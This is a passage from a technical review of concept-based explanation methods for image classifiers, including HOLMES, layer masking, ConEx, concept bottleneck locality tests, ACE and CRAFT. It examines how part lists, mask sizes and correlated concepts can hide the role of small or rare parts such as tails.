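| Ibex (ImageNet) | tail, legs, fur, hooves, feet, head | horns, beard |
| Ram (ImageNet) | legs, fur, hooves, feet, head | horns, tail |
| Bison (ImageNet) | hump, tail, legs, feet, hooves, fur, head | horns |
| Zebra (ImageNet) | tail, legs, fur, hooves, feet, head | stripes |
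| Persian cat (ImageNet) | head, tail, legs, fur, feet | whiskers, ears |

The rule about parts inside other parts explains why the cat's list lacks whiskers, but it does not explain well why the ibex's list lacks horns, which rise well above the head. The ibex has the same list as the zebra and the sorrel, so perhaps all three took their parts from a broader category in which horns are not typical. The sorting also did not follow the rule strictly, since hooves stayed on several lists although they are part of the feet, and the hog has both a "tail" and a "curly tail".

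The cow's tail disappeared in a different way. Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014) introduced PASCAL-Part in *Detect What You Can*, where they outlined animals' body parts to help a program detect the animals. They trained their program only on boxes around the head, torso and legs, and it could ignore any part that was too hard to detect, as the parts of small or blurry animals often are. But the dataset does include cow tails. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested AlexNet on them and got an average precision of 4.5 with the best combination of fifth-layer filters.

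For its animal parts, HOLMES followed *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a study that trained filters to respond to single parts. That study merged the cow's horns into its head and left out the tails of cows, horses and sheep. Dibitonto and colleagues made the cow's horn a separate part again and restored the horse's tail but not the cow's or the sheep's, and they give no reason for the difference. The PASCAL-Part lists also have no paws, because the 2017 study had merged them into the legs.

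An omission like this can change how much the other parts seem to contribute. Suppose that covering only an ibex's horns would halve the classifier's score for "ibex". HOLMES has no detector for horns, but its mask for the head may well cover some of them, and the explanation would then show a large drop for "head". A reader would learn that something around the head matters, but not whether the classifier would recognise an ibex without horns.

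Dibitonto and colleagues argue that using web images frees HOLMES from the "closed-world assumption" of labelled datasets. This is true of the images, since anyone can search for "ibex horns", but HOLMES searches only for parts on its list, so its concept set is still closed. The list also omits some parts that a network can represent. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found cow bellies and dog foreheads among the unlabelled parts in AlexNet's filters, and neither is on a HOLMES list.

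### Recognising a part in a close-up

The calibrated F1 score measures how well the new layers identify a part in pictures that were not used in training. An ordinary F1 score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. For a tail detector, recall is the share of tail pictures that it labels "tail", and precision is the share of its "tail" labels that are correct. Precision depends on how common tail pictures are in the test set, so a class with eight parts would tend to get lower ordinary F1 scores than a class with three, even if the detectors were equally good.

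Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, correct for this by calculating precision as if the part made up a fixed share $\pi_0$ of the test images:

$$\mathrm{Prec}_c=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}+\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Here TPR is the recall, and FPR is the share of pictures of other parts that the detector wrongly labels "tail". The correction makes the scores of different classes comparable, but each score still depends on $\pi_0$. A detector with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 scores 0.84 if $\pi_0$ is one half and 0.67 if it is one seventh, so it would pass HOLMES's threshold of 0.7 only in the first case. Dibitonto and colleagues do not state their value of $\pi_0$, so it is hard to tell how strict their threshold is.

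| | PASCAL-Part | ImageNet with web images |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 13 | 81 |
| Parts per class, on average | about 4 | about 7 |
| Training images per part | about 750, or 1,400 with altered copies | about 320 |
| Mean calibrated F1 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The scores fell as the number of parts rose, especially with the web images. Calibration should have removed the effect of having more labels to choose from, so the detectors probably confused the parts more often. Dibitonto and colleagues blame visual overlap, since a web picture of an animal's foot usually shows some of the leg too. They add that the kind of object may also matter, because tools had one to four parts, animals three to eight and vehicles mostly more than eight.

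Even a high score doesn't show whether the detector can find a small part in a whole photograph. The PASCAL-Part test images are close-ups, cropped around the part and made square to fit the network's input. A paw 22 pixels wide would have to be enlarged about ten times to fill that input. In the photograph that HOLMES explains, the same paw is only 22 pixels wide and is surrounded by the rest of the cat.

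This difference may explain some of the contrast with earlier work, since a network can have features that distinguish a large tail from a large head and still be poor at finding the tail on a cow. Dibitonto and colleagues take their results as further evidence that networks contain knowledge about parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested how well filters located parts within whole objects. They considered a part to have emerged in AlexNet if its average precision exceeded 30, and only 34 of 105 parts did. When both networks had been trained to detect objects, VGG16 did slightly better than AlexNet, with a mean of 26.1 over all the parts compared with 24.2.

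### Masks that are always the same size

The cut at the 83rd percentile marks the hottest 17 percent of the pixels, whatever the part. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 8,530 of 50,176, the area of a square 92 pixels wide. The only obvious exception is a heatmap that is empty or nearly so. Even with a perfectly placed mask, the fit depends on the size of the part:

| Part's share of the image | Pixels in the part | Most of the mask that can be the part | Most of the part that the mask can cover |
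|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (such as a paw) | 502 | 6% | 100% |
| 2% (such as a tail) | 1,004 | 12% | 100% |
| 10% (such as a head) | 5,018 | 59% | 100% |
| 30% (such as a torso) | 15,053 | 100% | 57% |

Dibitonto and colleagues chose the percentile by testing values from 75 to 90 on PASCAL-Part's training images and picking the one that best balanced several measures of heatmap quality. No value in that range would suit a tail, because even at the 90th percentile the mask would contain 5,018 pixels, and at most a fifth of them would show the tail.

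A mask that covers the whole tail therefore also covers at least 7,500 other pixels, probably showing the rump, the hind legs and some of the background. Suppose that covering only the tail would lower a horse's score by 3 percent, and covering only the other pixels would lower it by 30 percent. If the two effects add up, HOLMES records a drop of 33 percent for the tail. It would record the same drop if the tail accounted for 25 percent and the other pixels for 8 percent. The tail enters the explanation in both cases, although in the first its own effect is well below the 10 percent threshold.

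The recorded drop can instead understate how much a large body part matters. If a torso fills 30 percent of the image, at least 43 percent of the torso stays visible, which may be enough for the classifier to recognise the animal.

Removing a fixed area makes parts of different sizes easier to compare than removing exact outlines does. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out each part along its outline in PASCAL-Part and found a correlation of 0.87 between a part's average size and the resulting drop in the score. Larger parts may be more important, but removing a torso also removes far more of the picture than removing an ear. HOLMES removes about the same number of pixels for each part, so area cannot explain why one part has a larger drop than another. For a small part, though, most of the removed pixels belong to its neighbours.

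Dibitonto and colleagues checked the position of the heatmaps against the part boxes in PASCAL-Part using the per-pixel AUC, the probability that a random pixel inside the part's box is hotter than a random pixel outside it. A random heatmap would score 0.5. The part heatmaps averaged 0.74, compared with 0.66 for a stricter baseline, an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap of the whole object. The part heatmaps scored higher for 12 of the 13 classes, including cats (0.74 to 0.68) and cows (0.77 to 0.66). For aeroplanes, the part heatmaps scored 0.74 and the whole-object heatmap scored 0.76.

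This is reasonable evidence that the heatmaps carry some information about where the parts are. It is weaker evidence about the masks of small parts, since Dibitonto and colleagues give averages for classes and no separate figures for tails or legs. AUC can also be high for a small part even when most of the mask lies outside it. If a tail covered 2 percent of the image and all its pixels fell at random places within the hottest 17 percent, the AUC would be about 0.92, but only 12 percent of the mask would be tail.

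### How much the score dropped

Covering one part lowered the class score by an average of 49 percent on PASCAL-Part and 42 percent on ImageNet. Covering the part with the largest effect in each image lowered it by an average of 82 and 73 percent, respectively. Dibitonto and colleagues conclude that a single part accounts for almost the whole classification in most PASCAL-Part images.

However, the drops are too large to be separate contributions, since four drops of 49 percent would add up to almost 200 percent. The classifier may rely on several parts together, so that losing any one of them lowers the score sharply, or the masks may overlap and remove some of the same pixels. A useful control would be to cover a patch of the same size at a random place on the same animal. If that also halved the score, a 49 percent drop for the tail would be little evidence that the tail itself matters.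 HOLMES has no such control for individual parts.

The paper does compare a single heatmap for the whole image with chance. This heatmap is the sum of the part heatmaps, each weighted by its score drop. Dibitonto and colleagues removed pixels from the hottest to the coldest and recorded how quickly the class score fell. They also added pixels in the same order and recorded how quickly the score rose. The combined heatmap did much better than removing or adding patches in random order, and about as well as ordinary Grad-CAM. On PASCAL-Part, for instance, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.050 for HOLMES and 0.052 for Grad-CAM.

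These tests show that the highlighted regions together matter to the classifier, but they cannot show that the part names are right. Swapping the labels "tail" and "legs" on two part heatmaps would change neither the weighted sum nor any test score.

The same difficulty affects the finding that masking heads, tails and legs often caused large score drops for animals. Tails, unlike heads, are usually too small to fill much of their masks, so some of the effect credited to them may come from masking the hindquarters.

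In ImageNet, the mean of the largest drops varied by class, from 23 percent for the zebra to 95 percent for the Persian cat. The classifier may recognize zebras by their stripes, which would explain why covering any one part of the body has less effect. Stripes are not on the zebra's list of parts, and a grey patch over 17 percent of the image would leave many of them visible. HOLMES cannot test this explanation because it cannot remove the stripes and leave the rest of the zebra in place.

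### Parts that the reliability filter removes

Dibitonto and colleagues acknowledge that web images are noisy and that masks for neighbouring parts can be very similar, but say HOLMES has "intrinsic safeguards" because only parts with a sufficient F1 score enter the explanation and users can inspect each part's heatmap.

In one example, VGG16 correctly classified a photograph as a jaguar. The jaguar's list of parts has feet, fur, head, legs and tail, but the final explanation contains only the fur and tail. HOLMES rejected the feet and legs because their F1 scores were below 0.7. This was sensible because any score drop from their masks would have been misleading. Both masks included vegetation, and the leg mask also covered some of the head and tail.

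The filter rejects bad masks without replacing them, so the explanation omits the part. A reader who sees only "fur" and "tail" cannot tell whether the classifier ignored the legs or HOLMES was unable to test them. The F1 score measures the detector over the whole class, not on each photograph, so HOLMES will leave out the legs and feet for every jaguar, however clearly they show. An extra line such as "legs: detector too unreliable to test" would easily prevent this misunderstanding.

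The jaguar's head shows a different problem. Its detector passed the F1 threshold but highlighted nothing in this photograph, so HOLMES did not cover the head and recorded a score drop of zero. That zero could be mistaken for evidence that the head made no difference. The filter did not catch the detector's failure because a detector can be good on average and still fail on a particular image.

Such omissions are probably common with web images, where the mean F1 score was 0.70, the same as the threshold. If the scores are spread fairly evenly around the mean, about half of the parts would fall below the threshold. The explanations contained 2.28 parts on average, from lists of about seven. The standard deviation was 2.46, larger than the mean, which suggests that many explanations had one part or none and a few had many. Some parts were presumably left out because their score drops were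 below 10 percent, but the published averages do not show how many were missing for each reason.

The filter can also let through two parts whose masks are nearly the same. In a photograph of a sorrel, the masks for the legs and the hooves almost coincide, so their score drops must be similar whichever part the classifier uses. A detector may pass the filter because it can tell close-ups of hooves from close-ups of legs, but the two heatmaps may still cover the same area in the whole photograph. The final explanation included only one part of the sorrel, and a reader who saw that part alone would not know about the overlap. The second safeguard is useful here if users look at all the heatmaps, including those of the rejected parts.

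Neither safeguard helps with parts that never got a detector. A part can be rare on the web even when it is plainly visible on the animal. Dibitonto and colleagues left out small animals entirely because they could not find suitable pictures. A search for a butterfly's head mostly returned whole butterflies, and detectors trained on such images would have learned almost the same thing for every part. The problem was milder for larger animals, but after too many downloads "sorrel head" began to return plants, since sorrel is also a herb, and results were generally less relevant for parts that people seldom search for.

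The ibex's list lacks the horns and beard, an obvious gap, but adding them could make the head harder to detect separately. There are surely enough pictures of ibex horns, but many would also show the head, as would most pictures of the beard. The three detectors might then confuse their parts, and if their F1 scores fell below 0.7, HOLMES could drop the head as well. Dibitonto and colleagues found that the method works better with a few well-separated parts, and they suggest looking for a new way to select them. If the new lists favour such parts, the ibex's list will probably include the head but still omit the horns and beard.

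## Blanking out a small part: layer masking and the bird-tail test

With a better list of parts, HOLMES would still remove each part by painting it grey. Even if the paint covered a horse's tail exactly, the drop in the horse score could be misleading, because the network also responds to the colour and outline of the grey patch. The rest of the horse may also reveal what the patch covers, so the score might hardly fall even if the classifier normally uses the tail.

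### How a network responds to a painted patch

The network's early filters pick up the sharp edge around a painted region. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* shows this effect in ResNet-50, using a dog photograph with a square removed from the middle. When the researchers set the square to zero at every layer, a bright line appeared along its top edge in an early feature map. In later layers, a pattern of patches can resemble an object. For example, covering random squares of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph makes a ResNet more likely to classify it as a maze or a crossword.

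The colour of the paint matters too. ResNet-50 often classified a prairie grouse as a black grouse when the bird was painted black. Errors like this exaggerate the importance of whatever the paint covers. Painting sunglasses black makes them seem less important than they are, because the black shape still looks like sunglasses.

The researchers also tested how much the outline alone helps the network. They took images that the network had classified correctly and covered the object along its outline. Then they cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner of the image, which kept the masked area the same but destroyed the outline. Breaking up the mask also exposes some of the object, so accuracy should rise, but by less if the intact outline was already helping the network identify the object. For sunglasses and obelisks, the rise was much smaller with black or grey paint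 than with layer masking, the researchers' own method. For T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher with the intact mask.

These masks covered whole objects, but the outline of a part can be just as informative. A tail-shaped grey patch on a horse's hindquarters still shows that the horse has a tail and how long it is.

### Layer masking

Layer masking runs the network as if the image had a hole in it. A mask, with 1 for each visible position and 0 for each hidden one, passes through the network alongside the image, and the method updates both at every layer. If *x* is a layer's input, *m* its mask and $g_k$ a layer whose filters cover *k* by *k* values, the step is

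$$(x,\,m)\ \longmapsto\ \big(g_k(\mathrm{Pad}_k(x,m)),\ \mathrm{MaxPool}_k(m)\big)$$

The padding step, $\mathrm{Pad}_k$, sets the hidden values to zero, then fills the hole inward from its edge, one ring of cells at a time, for *k* rings. Each hidden cell that touches the visible region gets the average of its visible neighbours, so a cell next to values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 gets 0.7. The method then treats the filled cells as visible when it fills the next ring. Colours at the edge continue smoothly into the hole, so there is no sudden change for the filters to respond to.

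The layer then runs on the padded values. Each output can depend on visible positions, hidden positions or both. $\mathrm{MaxPool}_k$ marks an output as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible, and the next layer discards the others. Outputs that depend on both are kept because otherwise every layer with 3 by 3 filters would remove another cell along each edge of the visible region, which would soon disappear.

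Where a ResNet adds two sets of values, layer masking keeps only the positions visible in both. At the end, it averages each feature map over only the visible cells, so the zeros in the masked area do not lower the average.

To compare methods, the researchers removed more and more of each image and averaged ResNet-50's accuracy over the whole range, from nothing removed to everything removed:

| Regions removed | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
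|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, in random order | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Squares, most important first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Irregular segments, in random order | 0.395 | 0.463 | 0.551 |
| Irregular segments, most important first | 0.124 | 0.137 | 0.159 |

When squares were painted over, removing them at random did more harm than removing the most important ones first, probably because the network was responding to the pattern of squares. With layer masking, removing the most important squares first did more harm, as expected. Accuracy stayed above 70 percent with half of the squares removed. The tests with irregular segments are more relevant to a bird's tail, which is a single connected patch, but in those tests layer masking had a much smaller advantage over grey.

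Most of the improvement came from the padding. Averaged over all the ways of dividing and removing, accuracy was 0.440 with grey paint, 0.450 with layer masking that used zeros in place of padding, and 0.560 with the full method.

Layer masking also improved explanations. LIME, a widely used explanation method, removes random combinations of regions, fits a linear model to the resulting scores and ranks the regions by their weights. The researchers painted over the 20 squares that LIME ranked highest in grey. Accuracy fell to 61 percent when LIME had used grey paint to make the ranking, and to 33 percent when it had used layer masking. This is fairly strong evidence that painted patches distort explanations, because the final test also used grey paint, which should have favoured the grey ranking if anything.

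High accuracy alone would not prove that a method removes things cleanly, because a method that restored the missing content would have even higher accuracy. This is one reason the researchers did not fill the holes with an image generator, which may well draw a new snout on a dog whose snout was cut out.

Grey paint can work better than layer masking for networks trained on images partly covered with grey patches. When random squares were removed from images, a ResNet-50 trained this way had an average accuracy of 0.723 with grey paint and 0.605 with layer masking. For EfficientNet, which had similar training, the figures were 0.661 and 0.561. But when a pair of sunglasses was painted grey, its shape still helped the retrained ResNet-50 identify it, so this training solves only part of the problem.

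### Keeping only the beak

Layer masking can also hide everything except a chosen part. Someone who wants a concept vector for beaks can mask the rest of the image and record the values that remain, so that grass and feathers do not get into the vector. The padding then extends outward from the beak, which is a problem for small parts.

The first layer of ResNet-50 has filters 7 pixels wide that move 2 pixels at a time. If the visible part is a paw of 22 by 22 pixels, 196 filter positions touch it but only 64 lie entirely inside it. The other two-thirds include both paw and padding, and because the padding continues the paw's colours, they don't show clearly where the paw ends. For a part 120 pixels wide, only 18 percent of the positions include padding.

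Padding at later layers repeats this on coarser grids. On a 14 by 14 grid, the paw may fill a single cell. Its eight neighbours then receive that cell's value, and a 3 by 3 filter centred on the paw gets nine identical numbers. The cell keeps any shape information from earlier layers, but this layer cannot add more. The effect is less serious when the method removes a small object from a large image, since most of the visible region is far from the edge.

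*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan et al., 2026) therefore pads only at the first convolutional layer, though later layers still discard values from hidden pixels. According to the paper, this preserves the fine boundaries that are crucial for features such as beaks and eyes. The HU-MCD method, covered in the next section, uses a different variant of layer masking.

The rest of ConEx is automatic. A language model suggests visible features for each class, such as a "long sharp beak" for the green heron, and a segmentation program outlines them in photographs. For each concept, ConEx averages the network's values over 100 outlined examples and subtracts the average over 100 examples of other concepts:

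$$c=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}$$

ConEx then uses the vector *c* to map where the concept appears in a new photograph. It combines this map with an existing method for tracing a class score back to the feature maps.

| Test | ConEx | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Adding pixels to ImageNet photographs, most important first (higher is better) | 59.1 | 58.0 |
| Deleting pixels from them in the same order (lower is better) | 8.5 | 9.5 |
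| FunnyBirds: completeness | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| FunnyBirds: correctness | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| FunnyBirds: contrast between classes | 0.92 | 0.88 |

FunnyBirds is useful here because removing a tail leaves no patch. Its computer-generated birds have five parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail), and the program can draw the same bird without one of them. The correctness score compares the importance an explanation gives each part with the drop in the network's output when that part is missing. A score of 0.5 means no correlation between the two rankings and 1 means perfect agreement, so ConEx's 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.28, which is better than the other methods tested but still weak.

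None of these results shows whether padding at a single layer was responsible. Elisha and colleagues found that concept vectors made from outlined parts had a higher average cosine similarity to new examples of the concept (0.68) than vectors made from whole photographs (0.59). But they did not compare padding at one layer with padding at every layer, and they give no separate scores for beaks or eyes. Leaving out the later padding could also bring back some of the edge effects it was meant to prevent.

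ConEx can still leave out rare concepts, because it requires a concept to appear in at least 15 percent of a class's photographs. The goat's beard in the earlier example was visible in 20 of 100 goats, so it would just qualify. Elisha and colleagues tried lower thresholds and found that the extra concepts were noisy and made the explanations worse. The vectors needed fewer examples than one might expect. With 10 examples instead of 100, their similarity to new examples fell from 0.69 to 0.55, about the same as for competing methods.

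A second threshold could exclude small parts. It requires an IoU of at least 20 percent between the concept masks and the mask of the whole object. Elisha and colleagues define this overlap for all of a class's concepts together, but they also write that they discard concepts that fail either threshold. If they applied the threshold to each concept separately, a beak that filled 3 percent of a bird would always fail, because its IoU could be at most 3 percent. Their examples include a hornbill's yellow beak, but hornbills have very large beaks.

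ConEx also goes back to painting over part of the image when it measures how much a concept matters. It sets the concept's region to zero and records the relative drop in the class probability, much as HOLMES does with grey. Elisha and colleagues repeated their tests with blur, noise and patches from other images, and ConEx still outperformed the other methods. This supports the comparison between methods, but the drop for a particular beak could still depend on what replaces it.

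### The bird-tail test

Even a perfectly clean removal takes away only the part's own pixels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2024) tested whether bottleneck models, which have a unit for each concept, need those pixels to predict the concept. A concept's local region is the smallest set of pixels sufficient to determine whether the concept is present. A model respects locality if it predicts each concept only from that concept's region.

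Raman and colleagues measured this in three ways. For the first, *locality leakage*, they kept the concept's region fixed and searched for the change to the other pixels that most altered the prediction. For the second, *locality intervention*, they compared real images with the same correct label for the concept and recorded the largest difference in the model's predictions. Both numbers should be low.

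*Locality masking* compares two averages. If $g(x)_j$ is the model's prediction for concept *j* in image *x*, and $M_j(x)$ is the image with the region of concept *j* covered, the relevant masking score over *k* concepts is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|\,g(M_j(x))_j-g(x)_j\,\big|$$

The irrelevant masking score is the same average, computed with the mask over other, non-overlapping concepts. The prediction for the tail should change when the tail is covered, but not when the head is.

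The first experiment used synthetic images in which every position held either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so one shape gave no information about any other. Still, locality leakage was at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 for the deepest ones, on a scale where 1 means that a prediction can change completely. The search could produce very unnatural images, so this is evidence that the networks are sensitive to outside pixels, but not that they rely on them in ordinary pictures.

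The masking test also included photographs of everyday objects from COCO and the bird photographs in CUB. For each bird part, the mask covered the pixels within 30 percent of the image's width from the part's centre, leaving out any that were closer to the centre of another part. These were the average changes in the predictions of a standard bottleneck model:

| Images | Concept's own region covered | Another concept's region covered |
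|---|---|---|
| Synthetic shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday objects (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.113 | 0.107 |

For birds, masking the right part and masking another part had almost the same effect on predictions. The average change from masking a part's own region would be fairly low in any case, since a unit that correctly indicates "no red tail" need not change when the tail is covered. But that cannot explain why covering other parts had nearly the same effect. Covering the belly, for instance, changed predictions about the back by about 0.10. Three newer types of bottleneck model gave smaller changes on the birds but no clearer difference between masking the right part and masking another. The pattern was similar when the masks were an average colour instead of black.

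In a separate test, Raman and colleagues looked only at the colour and shape of the tail. They centred a circular mask on the tail and increased its radius from 1 to 30 percent of the image's width, this time letting it cover other parts nearby. At the largest radius, a circle that fits entirely within a square image covers 28 percent of it. They tracked the predictions in which the model was at least 75 percent confident before masking, expecting the confidence to fall toward 50 percent once the tail was covered. Larger masks changed the predictions more, but even the largest did not significantly change the confident ones.

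Raman and colleagues conclude that the model predicts the tail from correlated features, such as the colour of the chest. The training photographs may have encouraged this, because something hides the tail in some of them, and a model can then predict its colour correctly only by using another part of the bird. Tail shape is probably predictable too, because the visible parts may be enough to identify the species. The test shows that the model was still confident about a tail when none of its pixels were visible, but it doesn't show which parts the model used.

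A theorem in the same paper shows how accurate this kind of substitution can be. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly, and *s* clues among them each indicate the value of an unknown concept with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose also that each clue is present in at least a share β of the images. Some predictor that uses only the known concepts then has an error rate ε with

$$\varepsilon\le \alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

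With four clues, each 95 percent reliable and present in half of the images, the bound is 0.05 + 0.0625, or about 11 percent. The second term is the chance that none of the clues is present, assuming they occur independently, which is doubtful for the colours of a single bird. But the example shows that a model could predict tails with good accuracy without using any information from the tail.

### Correlated concepts

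Other experiments support this interpretation. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher edited the bill out of a bird photograph. Their bottleneck model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. After they removed the whole head, two of those predictions remained confident. The outline of a mask cannot explain the result, because the bill was missing from the edited picture. However, one example shows only that a model can make such predictions.

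The CUB labels make such shortcuts easy to learn. Birds with a blue forehead usually have a blue crown, and birds with yellow underparts usually have a yellow belly. Heidemann and colleagues found that, for strongly correlated pairs of concepts, accuracy was lower on images that showed only one of the two than on images that showed both or neither.

They then trained models on computer-generated scenes, controlling how often a torus (a doughnut-shaped ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together. When the two always appeared together in training, the model's accuracy in scenes where they appeared independently was 99.5 percent for the torus but only 43.1 percent for the icosphere. Accuracy for the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9 with the full training set, and at weaker correlations with less data.

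This is a particular problem for rare concepts. If 20 photographs show a goat's beard and 18 of them also show horns, only two show a beard without horns, so a model has very little evidence that beards and horns are different things. An ordinary test set with the same correlation would not expose the error. In one of the experiments with shapes, standard test accuracy did not reveal that the model had failed to learn the icosphere properly.

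Giving more weight in training to images with only one of the two concepts helped somewhat, raising the icosphere's accuracy from 71.9 to 80.6 percent at a correlation of 0.94. However, this requires a dataset with some such images, and real datasets usually have many correlated pairs of concepts.

Concept vectors have similar problems. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tested a bottleneck built from such vectors on CUB. Among correctly classified birds, the concept that contributed most to the classification was present in the image only 55 percent of the time. For one American redstart, the most important concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat was black.

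The researchers also checked whether a concept's heatmap highlighted the right part of the bird. For the most important concept, the centre of the part fell within the hottest twelfth of the image 13.3 percent of the time, only slightly better than the 8.3 percent or so expected by chance. In one photograph, the map for "grey leg" covered the whole bird. The researchers attribute the failures partly to natural correlations, and point out that hooved animals share many features besides hooves. A vector for "hooves" could therefore respond to a cow whose hooves are hidden in long grass.

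### Interpreting a small drop

Most of these experiments measured predictions of concepts, whereas HOLMES and ConEx measure the drop in a class score. But a classifier can compensate for a missing tail in much the same way. Consider an invented classifier that identifies a bird's species from its chest or its tail, whichever is visible:

| Region covered | Probability of the correct species |
|---|---|
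| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Tail | 0.88 |
| Chest | 0.85 |
| Chest and a tail-sized patch of the back | 0.83 |
| Chest and tail | 0.40 |

The drop of 0.02 for the tail means that the classifier can recognise this bird without seeing its tail, such as when a branch hides it. But the classifier does make some use of tails. When the chest is already covered, covering the tail causes a further drop of 0.45, whereas covering an equal area of the back causes one of only 0.02.

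If covering both had left the probability at 0.83, that would be better evidence that the tail does not matter, although the classifier might still be using the head as a substitute. Repeating the test with another colour or with layer masking would help rule out an effect of the paint. Recolouring the tail would also be useful, because a tail of the wrong colour might lower the probability much more than a missing one.

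Testing combinations of parts quickly becomes a lot of work, since ten parts make 45 pairs. The feature that makes up for the missing tail may also be one that nobody has thought to outline.

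## Finding concepts automatically: ACE and HU-MCD

Concept discovery methods cut photographs of one class into pieces and group the pieces that the network represents similarly. A person then names each group. Because these methods don't start from a list of names, they can find concepts that a list of parts would never include, such as the human hands in photographs of frogs. But a feature has to recur to form a group, so discovery helps much more with common concepts that people overlooked than with rare ones.

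### Grouping pieces of photographs

The best-known early method is ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation). In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) applied it to 100 ImageNet classes, using the convolutional network Inception-V3. For each class, they took 50 training photographs and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, using SLIC, a program that joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This gave 145 segments per photograph, or 7,250 per class. The coarse division should capture whole objects, and the finer ones parts and textures.

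ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, ignoring its proportions, and fills the space around it with grey. A tail 12 pixels wide and 42 long would end up as wide as it is long. ACE then records the network's activations for each segment at a late layer and groups the segments with K-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, here 25, to minimise the total squared distance from the segments to their nearest centres.

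Ghorbani and colleagues kept only the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster. They removed clusters that were too infrequent or too small, and calculated a TCAV score for each of the rest.

### A tail in 10 of 50 photographs

A cluster survives if it meets any one of three rules. Suppose that a horse's tail is visible in 10 of the 50 photographs and fills 2 percent of each. With 145 segments per photograph, that comes to about three tail segments in each, or 29 in all:

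| Rule for keeping a cluster | Minimum with 50 photographs | The tail |
|---|---|---|
| Segments from more than half of the photographs | 26 photographs | 10 photographs |
| Segments from more than a quarter of the photographs, and more segments than photographs | 13 photographs and 51 segments | 10 photographs and 29 segments |
| More than twice as many segments as photographs | 101 segments | 29 segments |

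The tail fails all three rules. It could meet the last one only by filling about 7 percent of each of the ten photographs, which would be a very large area for a tail.

The paper describes the trim to 40 segments before these rules. If the steps ran in that order, no cluster could have 51 segments, let alone 101, and only concepts from at least 26 photographs would survive. Ghorbani and colleagues presumably counted the segments before trimming, but the tail fails the rules either way.

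The tail may not even get its own cluster for the rules to reject. An average cluster has 290 segments, ten times as many as the tail. K-means minimises the total distance from segments to their cluster centres, and splitting a large, varied group often reduces this total more than giving a small group its own centre. For example, ACE listed wavy, calm and shiny ocean water as separate concepts. The tail segments would probably join a cluster of legs or fur, and the trim, which keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, could easily remove them.

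Ghorbani and colleagues deliberately removed infrequent clusters, such as grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van and has nothing to do with police vans. This is a sensible way to remove stray grass, but counting photographs does not separate it from a goat's beard. The rule was also unnecessary for the scoring, because they write that TCAV performs well with 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and the tail has 29.

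### Adding and removing the top five concepts

The concepts that ACE kept were easy for people to recognise. In one experiment, about 30 people had to find the odd one out among six images. They were right 99 percent of the time with ACE's concepts and 97 percent of the time with hand-labelled concepts from Broden. In another, people had to describe a concept in one word, and on average 56 percent chose the same word or a synonym.

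To test whether the concepts mattered to the network, Ghorbani and colleagues divided 1,000 new photographs into segments and assigned each segment to the most similar concept. They then added or removed concepts in order of TCAV score. Adding the top five concepts to an empty image restored accuracy to about 80 percent of its original level. Removing the top five from the full photographs made the network misclassify more than 80 percent of those it had classified correctly.

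This is good evidence that the top concepts cover regions that matter, although painting regions grey probably exaggerates the effect of removing them. The test is poor at detecting missing concepts, because every segment has to be assigned to some concept. If the tail has no cluster, its segments might be assigned to "legs", and removing the legs would also remove the tail. The explanation could then score well even though it attributes the tail's effect to the legs. Rarer features may account for some of the accuracy that the top five concepts failed to restore, but an average over all the photographs cannot show whether they do.

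ACE did better with common features that people might not have thought to test. For the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked. HOLMES would not have tested jerseys, because it looks up the parts of an object and a jersey is not part of a ball.

### Crops and factors

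*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard et al., 2022) replaces ACE's segments with rectangular crops. Networks are often trained on crops, so an enlarged crop is a less unusual input than a segment surrounded by grey. CRAFT also selects photographs by the network's prediction rather than the human label, so the photographs for "goat" include other animals that the network misclassified as goats.

The method runs each crop through part of the network and averages each feature map at a chosen layer. The results form a table *A* with one row per crop and one column per feature map. CRAFT then looks for a small number of concept vectors, the columns of *W*, that can approximately rebuild every row when added together in different amounts. The amounts are in the table *U*, and neither table may contain negative numbers:

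$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert A-UW^{\mathsf T}\rVert^2$$

With non-negative matrix factorisation, a crop can contain several concepts, such as some horn and some grass, whereas each segment in ACE belongs to a single cluster.

The expression to be minimised is the total squared error over all the crops, which puts rare patterns at a disadvantage. Suppose that a pattern appears in *m* crops with strength *a*, and that it does not overlap with any other pattern. Leaving it out adds

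$$\tfrac12\,m\,a^2$$

to the error. With room for only a limited number of factors, the best choice is the patterns for which this amount is largest.

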